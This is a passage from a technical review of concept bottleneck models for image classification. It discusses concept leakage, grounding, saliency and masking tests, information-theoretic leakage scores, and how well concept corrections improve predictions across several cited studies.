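Leakage concerns the information that a concept's predicted value passes to the label predictor, not the evidence behind that value. A predicted concept is grounded when it depends on the part of the input that shows the concept. Suppose that the species with black wings in a dataset are exactly those with hooked beaks. A concept predictor could then detect only the beak and still predict "black wings" with perfect accuracy, but its prediction would not be grounded because it would not depend on the wings.

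Leakage and poor grounding can occur separately. If the beak-based predictor gives a plain yes or no that always matches the annotation, it does not leak, because its output carries no information beyond the annotation, but it is still not grounded. A score that depends only on the pixels of the wings is grounded, but it leaks if it rises slightly with the gloss of the feathers.

Because the bird data's concept labels are assigned by species, a model can score well on concepts it has no visible evidence for. If it recognises a crow by its head, it can get all of the labels right, including those for a tail outside the frame. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the species-level labels match a worker's labels for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. They infer that a model with much higher concept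 accuracy, such as the 97% in Koh and colleagues' experiments, must be predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible. This inference is a little too strong, because only one untrained worker labelled each photograph and some of the disagreement will be due to that worker's mistakes.

Poor grounding also affects corrections. If the score for "curved beak" tracks the species rather than the beak's shape, the label predictor learns to treat the score as evidence of the species. A person who inspects the beak and corrects the score then enters a value that means something different from what the label predictor learned.

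### Saliency maps

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested CBMs against three goals from Koh and colleagues. Interpretability means that people can tell which concepts matter for the answer, predictability means that the concepts alone are enough to predict the answer, and intervenability means that replacing predicted concepts with their true values improves the predicted answer. They used the same knee x-ray and bird data as Koh and colleagues, and the same weights on the concept loss (λ = 1 for x-rays and λ = 0.01 for birds).

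In their main numerical test, which concerns predictability, Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray models with only one of the ten concepts at a time. They compared these models with a "concept oracle", which predicts the grade from the radiologists' own score for that concept. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 grade units, depending on the concept, while the joint CBM's error was 0.44 to 0.50. To beat the oracle by that much, the joint CBM must have used information beyond the true concept, which is leakage. The independent and sequential CBMs stayed much closer to the oracle, although the sequential one still beat it on nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues ran no intervention experiment. Their text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which training scheme did best in Koh and colleagues' experiments.

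To check whether concept predictions rested on the right evidence, they made saliency maps, which score each pixel by its influence on a chosen output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the concept score changes as a pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image, here random noise, changes it step by step into the photograph, and adds up each pixel's contribution along the way.

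Margeloiu and colleagues chose training photographs for which both a joint and an independent CBM had predicted the concept correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg, and the maps for "bill shape" also fell largely outside the bill. In independent training, the answer does not influence the concept predictor, so that influence cannot be the only reason the maps miss the relevant parts. The conclusion that none of the concepts had a meaningful counterpart in the image is too broad, because it rests on a few bird attributes. The paper describes using the same method to check whether a knee x-ray concept corresponds to the right bone, but the published maps are all of birds.

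Saliency maps can also mislead. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) found that some methods produce nearly the same map when random weights replace much of what the network has learned. Even methods that pass this check can mislead, because the features at one position in a deep network can encode information from elsewhere in the image, as *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out. A bright spot on the wing might therefore mark a place where the network holds information about the head. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing methods were poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

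This objection doesn't apply to the one-concept result, which uses no maps, but it does mean that this evidence doesn't establish that "wing pattern" depends on the whole bird. A more direct test of grounding is to remove the part that a concept describes and see whether the concept's score falls.

In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) show a CBM that gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of a bird, and 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the photograph. In *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on label-free CBMs, which get their concept labels from other AI models instead of people. They blacked out a box around the relevant part of each image, and the concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value, according to Saralajew and colleagues' summary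 of the results.

### Changing the rest of the image

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, made a systematic study of such changes. They define a concept's local region as a minimal set of input features that fully determines the concept, such as the pixels of the tail for "tail colour". A concept predictor respects locality if changes outside this region leave its score alone. They measured this in three ways:

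- In the adversarial test, an algorithm alters everything outside the local region in whatever way changes the concept score most. The result is the size of that change, from 0 to 1. Raman and colleagues call it "locality leakage", but it is not information leakage.
- In the comparison test, they look for another real image with the same label for the concept and take the largest difference between the two scores.
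- In the masking test, they cover a region with a constant colour. Covering the concept's own region should change its score a lot, and covering the region of an unrelated concept should barely change it.

The adversarial test used artificial images with up to eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The concepts were the shapes at each position. Raman and colleagues chose the shapes independently, so the shape at one position didn't help predict the shape at another. Their models had three to seven layers, and all of them learned the concepts perfectly. Even so, changes elsewhere in the image could move a concept score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the seven-layer models. The effect of depth remained when they held constant either the number of parameters or the area of the image that can influence one unit.

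The table shows the average change in the concept score, first after masking the concept's own region and then after masking an unrelated one. COCO is a set of photographs of everyday scenes, with concepts such as whether a bowl is present. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and a probabilistic CBM also models how uncertain that vector is.

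| Model | Artificial shapes | Birds (CUB) | Scenes (COCO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.500 / 0.052 | 0.113 / 0.107 | 0.144 / 0.095 |
| CEM | 0.380 / 0.355 | 0.035 / 0.034 | 0.024 / 0.020 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 / 0.329 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.024 / 0.008 |
| Label-free CBM | not tested | 0.053 / 0.052 | not tested |

On birds, covering the relevant part affected the model's concept predictions hardly more than covering an unrelated one. In one photograph, the model predicted the tail colour just as well with the tail covered. These results support Margeloiu and colleagues' suspicion about bird concepts without relying on saliency maps. The dataset marks each part with only a point, so a mask around that point may leave some of a wing visible. However, even large masks over the tail did little to change confident predictions about it, and results were similar when Raman and colleagues filled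 the masks with average colours instead of black.

With the artificial shapes, however, covering a shape changed its score by 0.5, the change expected when a certain answer becomes a 50/50 guess, while covering another shape changed it by only 0.05. On ordinary images, this seven-layer CBM evidently uses the right shape, even though the adversarial test could change its scores completely with carefully designed changes elsewhere in the image. The adversarial test is therefore better evidence about robustness than about what a concept normally depends on.

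That also weakens Raman and colleagues' suggestion to use CEMs or probabilistic CBMs. These models had lower adversarial scores on the shapes, at 0.72 and 0.64 respectively against 1.0 for the CBM. But in the masking test, covering the wrong shape affected them almost as much as covering the right one, so they look less well grounded than the plain CBM.

### Why concepts that occur together cause trouble

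In the comparison test, scores became more consistent as the training data covered more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, the largest difference fell to 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for birds and scenes. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, because the test's formula requires only that the two images share a label, and the relevant part can look different in each.

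Raman and colleagues also prove why a lack of variety is a problem. Suppose a model knows the values of several other concepts, and s of these values can serve as cues to a target concept. Each cue occurs with probability at least β and, when it occurs, gives the wrong value for the target with probability at most α. Then there is a predictor that uses no direct evidence of the target and has an error of at most α + (1 − β)^s. It checks the cues in order and follows the first one that occurs. The term (1 − β)^s covers the cases in which no cue occurs. With ten cues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the error is at most about 8%. The proof multiplies the probabilities as if the cues were independent, an assumption the theorem does not state. It also shows only that such a predictor exists, and training may not find it.

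The usual checks for leakage can miss this kind of failure. Raman and colleagues computed purity scores, which measure how well predicted concepts predict one another, for models of different depths. One of the scores stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 at every depth, while the adversarial results varied widely. The researchers also added a connection that can reduce leakage by letting information reach the answer without passing through the concepts. Even with this connection, the adversarial scores of models with five and seven layers stayed close to 1.

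### Data that lead models to the right region

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues argue in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) that the fault lies in the data, not in the CBM itself. They propose that grounded concepts require accurate annotations and concepts that occur in varied combinations. The bird data meet neither condition because they use one list of attributes for each species.

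To test this, they generated images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, such as the four of clubs, and the answer was the type of hand in Three Card Poker. For one set, they drew cards at random from the full pack of 52, and for another, they balanced the types of hand. For the third, they always used the same three cards for each type of hand, so the set needed only 11 cards. The annotations were exact in all three sets, and the CBMs predicted the concepts with at least 99.9% accuracy.

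Furby and colleagues traced each prediction back to the pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that divides a score among the units of each earlier layer in turn. They then calculated what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. In the random and balanced sets, it was between 70% and 80% for most concepts. In a standard network trained without concept labels, it was 30% to 40%, about the one-third expected by chance.

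With fixed hands, the share was low for most concepts. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, so nothing in the training data indicated which name belonged to which card. The four of clubs and the four of spades each appeared in two different hands, and the model used the right card for both. It did less well on some other cards that also appeared in more than one hand, so a little variety helps but is not always enough. Inaccurate labels cannot explain the failures, because the annotations were accurate in every set.

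This rebuttal also relies on saliency maps, but here the same method gave clearly different results for different training data, so the maps reflect at least some of what the models learned. The masking results for the artificial shapes support the rebuttal too. Those images also had accurate labels and varied combinations, and the plain CBM used the right shape.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Furby and colleagues trained CBMs on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays, with 13 findings such as "fracture" as concepts, and compared the saliency maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Models trained with labels specific to each image produced maps that differed between concepts, whereas models trained on a version with one fixed list of findings used similar regions for all of them. But for every concept, on average less than 40% of the relevance fell inside the outline,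 and for some concepts, such as "lung opacity", the models trained on the fixed-list version scored higher. Furby and colleagues suggest that a model that uses the same region for every concept will sometimes match an outline by luck.

The x-ray test has other limitations. Software extracted the training labels from written reports, so they were not fully accurate, and concept accuracy was only 75%. The versions with fixed lists contained far fewer images. The maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed Adebayo and colleagues' check.

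Saralajew and colleagues tested the same idea on bird photographs, without using saliency maps. Their model computed each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could identify the exact patch behind every score. They trained it once with species-level labels and once with labels for individual photographs, using the same 112 attributes both times. With species-level labels, the patch lay near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model had learned to use the head, which is distinctive in many species, to predict concepts about the rest of the bird.

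With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body. These labels reduced the reliance on the head, which is consistent with Furby and colleagues' argument, but only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts came from the right place. Saralajew and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether the patch was closer to the correct part than to another part with the same attribute. With photograph-level labels, it was closer 57% of the time, compared with 52% for species-level labels and 50% by chance.

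They also tested a CEM trained with species-level labels by blurring the part of each photograph relevant to a concept. The concept's probability fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would have given a reader little indication of why.

Yan and colleagues take a more direct approach by giving the model the locations of the concepts during training. Their EA-CBM computes a map of evidence for each concept and averages it to get the concept's score. Training rewards positive evidence inside the annotated region and a score that falls more when that region is disturbed than when another region is. They evaluated the model with a measure from Huang and colleagues, which draws a box around the peak of a concept's map and checks whether the box contains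 the right part. On six datasets, EA-CBM beat the best of twelve other CBMs by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points. It still came first when only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions. Yan and colleagues ran these tests on their own model, and the measure is very close to what they trained it to do.

### Concepts learned from other data

The preceding models learned concepts from the same kind of images that they later classified, but post-hoc CBMs often learn them from other sources. They start with a trained network and keep its weights fixed. A small added layer, the concept projection, is then trained to turn the network's activations into concept scores for a label predictor. The concept labels can come from an auxiliary dataset, such as a general collection of images labelled for stripes and other features, or from a model that matches images with text.

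Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept projection faithful if it minimises the expected error in the concepts over the task's own distribution of images and true concepts. Faithfulness differs from grounding because it depends only on how well the projection predicts the concepts, not on which pixels it uses. If black wings always occur with hooked beaks in the task, a projection that predicts black wings from the beak can still be faithful. It is unfaithful if it learned to rely on the beak from the auxiliary data and then fails in a task where the two features don't always occur together.

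A difference between the auxiliary images and the task images is called a covariate shift if the concepts keep their meaning. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a result from learning theory to bound its effect. The concept error on the task is at most the error on the auxiliary data, plus half the distance d between the two sets of images, plus two terms that they treat as constant or negligible. To estimate d, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. The distance is 0 if the classifier can only guess (ε = 0.5) and 2 if it is always right. In the latter case the bound is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing, although d may still be useful for ranking datasets.

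They tested this on Elements, a set of artificial images of objects with a shape, a colour and a texture. The task was to classify images of single objects into 36 classes. The table shows accuracy in per cent for each of the four sources from which the projection learned its concepts. In the last column, the learned label predictor is replaced with a fixed one that applies the true rule from concepts to classes.

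| Source of the concepts | Concepts, source images | Concepts, task images | Answer, learned predictor | Answer, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 100 | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 82 | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |

With visually different images, the concepts scored very well on their source data and the model classified every object correctly, but the true rule got only 21% of the classes right. The learned label predictor had adapted to concept scores that no longer matched the concepts' names. In the second row, concept accuracy was only 70%, but the true rule still worked. The projection had found almost the right direction for each concept in the network's activations, so its errors may come mostly from a misplaced threshold between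 yes and no.

The estimated distance between datasets correlated with the actual loss of concept accuracy, at above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a test with bird photographs and an auxiliary dataset. The distance is a practical warning sign because people can compute it without concept labels for the task.

Labels from other AI models avoid the shift but contain errors. When Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced a random 25% of the true labels with wrong ones, the projection still reached 98% concept accuracy, because the mistakes largely cancelled out. With labels from CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, it reached only 56%, because CLIP's mistakes were systematic and the projection learned them.

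Schmalwasser and colleagues also used Elements to separate unfaithfulness from leakage. When the projection was learned from the task's own images, concept error was zero, but NICC, a leakage score where zero means no leakage, was 0.56. The concepts were faithful, but the label predictor still used extra information in their scores. To test unfaithful concepts without leakage, they again replaced the learned label predictor with the true rule. The projections learned from other images had concept errors between 0.32 and 0.50, while NICC was zero.

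That score is zero by definition, because a fixed rule cannot learn to use extra information, so this half of the demonstration is a logical point and not a measurement. In the measurements with learned label predictors, NICC was highest for the faithful projection and lowest, at 0.41, for the projection trained on visually different images. Choosing the model with the least measured leakage would therefore have selected the one whose concepts worked worst under the true rule.

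## How leakage is measured

A leakage score measures how much a predicted concept reveals beyond what its name describes. The main scores use two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information. Entropy, H, is the average uncertainty about a variable, in bits. It equals the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the value that occurs. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Identifying one of 200 equally common bird species takes about 7.6 bits, while an attribute present in a tenth of the photographs has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

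In these terms, mutual information is a drop in entropy, I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A), where H(B | A) is the uncertainty about B that remains after learning A. No variable can convey more information than its own entropy. The annotation of that bird attribute can therefore supply at most 6% of the information needed to name the species, while a soft score for the same attribute does not have this limit.

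### The CTL and ICL scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned the two forms of leakage into scores. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) concerns information about the answer. For concept i, it is

CTLi = max(0, [I(Ĉi; Y) − I(Ci; Y)] / H(Y)),

where Ĉi is again the predicted concept, Ci its annotation and Y the correct answer. Dividing by H(Y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

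In the example of four images without a 4, half the digits are odd, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The annotation for "is 4" is always "no", so it conveys 0 bits. The soft score separates odd from even perfectly, so it conveys the full bit. CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value. If the model rounds the score to yes or no, CTL falls to 0.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares pairs of concepts:

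ICLij = max(0, I(Ĉi; Ĉj)/√(H(Ĉi)·H(Ĉj)) − I(Ci; Cj)/√(H(Ci)·H(Cj))).

It measures how much more strongly two predicted concepts depend on each other than their annotations do. This differs slightly from the earlier definition of inter-concept leakage, which relates a predicted concept to another concept's annotation. If two scores both rise in bright photographs, ICL goes up even when brightness has nothing to do with either concept. The formula is also undefined for a concept whose annotation never varies, such as "is 4" in the example, because the second fraction becomes zero divided by zero. And a continuous score has no finite entropy in the ordinary sense, so the first fraction depends on how researchers estimate entropy.

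Parisini and colleagues estimate all these quantities from the distances between each test example and its three nearest neighbours. They count model A as leakier than model B if both scores are clearly higher for A, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. If one score is higher for A and the other is higher for B, the comparison is inconclusive. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies this rule to models that diagnose a severe lung condition. The models had similar CTL, but one had a lower ICL and so counted as less leaky.

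*Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports an average CTL of 0.157 for one method of building CBMs and 0.184 for another, on photographs of animals. This means that a predicted attribute carried, on average, 16% to 18% of the information needed to name the animal, beyond what its annotation carried. Such figures are hard to compare between papers because papers use different measures. Alshami and colleagues use CTL in their benchmark, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two older scores, and *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) divides both parts of ICL by the entropies of the predicted concepts, which changes its values.

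### Do the scores predict what happens after corrections?

A label predictor that relies on leaked information should become less accurate when someone replaces the concept scores with true values. Parisini and colleagues used this to test their leakage scores. They gave each model the true value of every concept and compared its accuracy with that of a label predictor trained on true concepts. They call the difference the intervention score, and it is zero for a model that uses true values as well as it could.

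The first test used pairs of models that the usual measures cannot tell apart. Two soft CBMs trained on Shapes3D, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01, both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. After full correction, the model with λ = 0.1 still got every answer right, while the other's accuracy fell to about 33%. CTL and ICL correctly ranked this pair and one pair from each of two other artificial datasets.

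They then trained many soft and logit CBMs with different values of λ and correlated each leakage score with the intervention score. They included the older Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which trains small networks to predict every annotated concept from each of the other predicted concepts. The tabular data are from Mahinpei and colleagues' task with three random numbers, dSprites contains simple white shapes, and the skin data are 6,498 lesion images with 18 concepts.

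| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Tabular, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, unrelated concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, unrelated concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
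| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL had a statistically significant correlation on all eight datasets and beat OIS on every one. By Parisini and colleagues' own figures, ICL was significant on only five datasets and beat OIS on only five, though they say it did both on all eight. OIS also gave clearly positive values for hard CBMs, where CTL and ICL stayed close to zero, and it varied a lot when they recomputed it for the same model.

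The phrase "strongly predictive" in the paper's abstract fits some datasets better than others. A correlation of 0.84 accounts for about 70% of the variation in the intervention score, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only 24%. The models in each comparison also differed mainly in λ, which varied by a factor of 1,000 or more. A low λ makes models leak and respond badly to corrections, so any quantity that tracks λ would predict the intervention score fairly well. The matched pairs are stronger evidence, but there were only three.

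### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues varied one aspect of the design at a time and compared the scores. Weak supervision of the concepts was the clearest cause of leakage. Leakage fell as the supervision weight λ rose, but it levelled off above zero. Beyond a λ of about 10, some models stopped learning the task properly, and in soft CBMs on Shapes3D leakage rose again. Even at the best λ, models that passed concepts as logits leaked more than models that passed them as probabilities.

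Leaving out concepts usually increased leakage, as Mahinpei and colleagues had found on a small scale. Parisini and colleagues shortened the concept lists of five datasets, keeping, for example, only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, and trained soft CBMs at three values of λ. The models with the shorter list leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

The remaining cause is a label predictor that is too simple. Designers often choose a linear one because people can read its weights, but it can only compute a weighted sum of the concept scores. If the answer depends on a combination of concepts, joint training can distort the scores until their weighted sum gives the right answer. Models with a linear label predictor leaked more in seven of nine comparisons on tasks meant to be non-linear. However, three of the nine are doubtful. The rule printed for the tabular task is equivalent to "the third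 concept and at least one of the other two", which a linear predictor can compute exactly by giving the third concept double weight. The rule therefore cannot explain why the linear predictor in the paper was right only 68.7% of the time, even with true concepts.

Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the annotations before building a CBM. If even a flexible predictor does badly, the concepts are probably incomplete. If no further annotations are available, they advise against a concept-based approach for that task and dataset.

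### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced the concept embedding model (CEM) in 2022. For each concept, the network computes two vectors from the image, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", and uses them to estimate the probability p that the concept is present. The label predictor receives the mixture p·ĉ⁺ + (1 − p)·ĉ⁻. A user corrects a concept by setting p to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. Training includes random corrections so that the label predictor learns to respond to them.

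The concept loss acts on p and does not prevent the vectors from carrying other information. Correcting a concept does not remove that information. When a person tells the model that a bird has black wings, the correction selects the "present" vector that the network computed from that photograph, including whatever else the vector encodes.

CTL does not work on vectors, because estimates of mutual information have errors that depend on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the estimate for a yes-or-no annotation from the one for a 16-number vector would mix those errors into the result. Parisini and colleagues therefore dropped the subtraction and computed I(vector; Y)/H(Y), averaged over the concepts. Across the CEMs they trained, this quantity rose and fell with the accuracy of the answer, whereas concept accuracy did not. They also cite the CEM's designers' finding that removing up to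 90% of the bird attributes barely changed the model's accuracy on species.

Stronger supervision did not help as it does in a CBM. With a higher λ and more frequent corrections during training, the vectors became more informative about their own concepts but also about the others. CTL and ICL fell when computed on the probabilities p. Someone who computed the scores only on p would wrongly conclude that leakage was decreasing, because the information remained in the vectors that the label predictor uses.

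On the tabular and bird data, Parisini and colleagues also found an effect they call alignment leakage, in which the vector matching a concept's true value contained more information about the answer than the other vector did. Correcting a concept then improves the answer partly because it selects the more informative vector. This makes corrections a poor test of a CEM, since a model with severe leakage can respond to them perfectly. The effect did not appear on the other three datasets.

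They conclude that CEMs leak "regardless of the hyperparameter choice", but they tried only low and high values of λ and of the correction rate, a narrower range than the phrase suggests. The score without subtraction also cannot establish leakage alone, because it would be positive even for a vector that encoded only its concept. The better evidence is that the vectors for a single concept formed separate clusters for different answers and for different values of other concepts, and that accuracy held up without most of the concepts. Together these findings strongly suggest that CEMs leak, but they don't measure how much.

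### Measuring all the concepts together

CTL looks at one concept at a time. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure for the whole list:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

This measure is the information about the answer that the predicted concepts add once all the true ones are known. They estimate it by training one classifier to predict the answer from the annotations and another to predict it from both the annotations and the predicted concepts, then taking the average drop in cross-entropy loss from the first to the second. In the four-image example, the first classifier can only guess and the second is always right, so the measure gives 1 bit, the same as CTL.

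To validate the measure, Makonnen and colleagues generated data in which they controlled the amount of leakage. Each example had 500 or 2,500 random features. The first b features determined 50 or 200 yes-or-no concepts. The remaining features influenced the "predicted" concept scores but not the true concepts. The researchers calculated these scores with a formula instead of training a model. The answer, one of five classes, depended on both the true concepts and the leaked features. Raising b left fewer features to leak, so a sound estimate of leakage should fall. They tried 30 values of b under various sample sizes and noise levels, averaging five runs for each setting.

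The estimates fell in nearly all conditions, but their reliability depended on the type of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, gave the steadiest results. Random forests, another method based on decision trees, often gave negative values, which are impossible for the true quantity. A negative estimate means that the second classifier did worse despite having more information. The estimate will also be positive without any leak if the first classifier fails to learn how the answer depends on the true concepts and the soft scores make that relation easier to learn.

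The experiment shows that the measure can rank models correctly, but not that its estimates in bits are accurate, because the researchers did not compare them with a known amount of leakage. In a preliminary test with real joint CBMs, again on artificial data, the estimate fell as λ rose. The researchers leave tests on photographs and medical data to future work.

### Leakage that cancels out

The two measures can disagree, and the reason is a property of mutual information. For any single concept,

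I(Ĉi; Y) − I(Ci; Y) = I(Ĉi; Y | Ci) − I(Ci; Y | Ĉi).

CTL uses the left side. The first term on the right is the leaked information, and the second is the legitimate information that the prediction has lost. CTL is therefore a net quantity, so a prediction that loses 0.3 bits of legitimate information and gains 0.3 bits of leaked information scores zero.

Small errors in predicting a concept can hide leakage from CTL. Suppose four equally common species differ in whether their wings are black and whether their beaks are hooked, so that naming the species takes 2 bits. The annotation "black wings" supplies 1 bit. A predictor that gets the wings wrong at random in 5.3% of photographs conveys only 0.7 bits about them. If its exact score also shifts slightly with the shape of the beak, that can add 0.3 bits about the beak. The total is again 1 bit, so CTL is zero, and the concept accuracy of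 almost 95% would still look respectable. Makonnen and colleagues' measure gives 0.3 bits in the same case. Parisini and colleagues attribute a negative difference to poor concept learning rather than leakage, but both can be present at once.

Averaging also hides leakage that is spread thinly across many concepts. If 112 bird attributes each had a CTL of 0.01 and the leaked information didn't overlap, together they would identify the species, but the average would still be only 0.01. Some leakage appears only when scores are combined. In Havasi and colleagues' example, a model marks a cat by scoring "fur" slightly above "tail". If the general level of both scores varied from photograph to photograph, neither score alone would reveal much about the animal, but their order would. CTL would then be close to zero. ICL might rise because the two scores move together, but it would not show that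 their order identifies the animal.

### Robots and Sudoku boards

Real datasets make it hard to tell whether a model failed because of its design or because of its annotations. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by generating the data. In its main task, a model classifies small images of cartoon robots into two fictional types. A known formula assigns each robot's type based on eight body parts, such as a round head or pointy feet, with a little randomness. Someone who knew every part could reach 99% accuracy.

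The researchers gave the models different concept lists. The "oracle" list contained seven of the eight parts in the formula. The "discovered" list imitated what annotators might list after seeing a limited sample. It replaced "pointy feet" with six specific foot shapes, but the test robots had ten foot shapes. So for 40% of the test robots, all six foot concepts were false, and no correction could indicate whether the feet were pointy.

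An ordinary network classified 88% of the robots correctly. The plain CBM with the oracle list classified 84.5% correctly, and 92.0% after the researchers corrected the concepts it was unsure about. With the discovered list, corrections raised its accuracy from 77.6% to 85.7%, still below the ordinary network. None of the other designs they tried beat that network with the discovered list either, including those that can pass along information missing from the list. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read the missing foot shape from the CEM's vectors with 99% accuracy, so that information had leaked into them. But a probe trained on familiar feet was between 30% and 90% accurate on unfamiliar ones, depending on the training run, and the label predictor made little use of the information.

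Automatic annotation led to a different failure. When CLIP supplied the concept labels, correcting the CBM's concepts with true values lowered its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced each selected score with the model's own answer, rounded to yes or no. This left the model's yes-or-no answers about the concepts unchanged, yet accuracy on the affected robots fell by 11.3 percentage points, compared with 14.7 for the true values. With concepts written by a language model, both replacements lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the exact scores. Some of it may not be due to leakage, because the replacement values were near the extremes of the training range, and a label predictor can perform poorly on unusual inputs.

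The source of the corrections also mattered. A simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time overall, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the possible gain for the CBM, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model was guessing about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correction.

In a second task, models checked whether completed Sudoku boards were valid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. They could decline to answer, but had to be right on 99% of the boards they judged. The plain CBM could judge 79.8% of the boards and an ordinary network only 2.6%. The comparison favours the CBM because it learned from 27 annotations per board as well as the overall verdict. With blurrier images, the CBM could judge only 58.8% of the boards, because small errors in the 27 concepts add up.

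### A low score for a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues also computed CTL and ICL for four designs trained on the discovered list. The table's last column shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when they replaced concept scores with the model's own yes-or-no answers, counting only the robots they intervened on.

| Model | CTL | ICL | Change with own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
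| Plain CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based model (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The leakage scores come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. But the ECBM's CTL score is the lowest of the four models, at about a thirtieth of the plain CBM's. An ECBM learns to judge how well an image, a set of concepts and an answer fit together. Until someone corrects a concept, this one predicts the answer from the image alone. Because the answer doesn't depend on the concept scores, there is little reason for them to carry extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga counts such bypasses as leakage, and by that standard the ECBM leaks the most of the four.

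A CTL near zero thus suggests only that the predicted concepts, taken individually, carry no more information about the answer on balance than their annotations do. It does not establish whether the answer depends on the concepts. The test with the model's own answers addresses that question more directly. Any correction switches the ECBM from using the image to using the concepts, and its accuracy fell by 6 points even though no concept had changed. However, a drop in accuracy is not always a sign of leakage, because rounding a score of 0.6 up to 1 also discards warranted uncertainty.

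The plain CBM shows that a positive score can be harmless. Its predicted probabilities carried about 5% of the information needed for the answer beyond what the annotations carried, but its accuracy did not change when the researchers rounded those probabilities. Its label predictor, like any that is trained independently, had never learned to decode the exact probabilities.

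## Whether leakage does harm

Critics say that leakage does two kinds of harm. One is that replacing a wrong concept with its true value no longer improves the model's answer and may even worsen it. The other is that the explanation misleads readers, who will assume that the concepts listed next to an answer produced it. Researchers can test for the first harm by correcting concepts and measuring accuracy. The second is harder to test because it depends on what people infer. One harm can also occur without the other. For example, a model whose answer depends mostly on unnamed units that corrections don't change may respond well to corrections, even though its list of concepts omits most of what it used.

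### Corrections in the original experiments

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert who knows the true value of every concept. For the knee x-rays, they replaced predicted concepts with the radiologists' scores one at a time, in a fixed order chosen using validation data, and recomputed the grade after each replacement. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, which was much larger than any difference between the CBMs and the standard network. They took this as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone, but said that only careful studies with people could show it.

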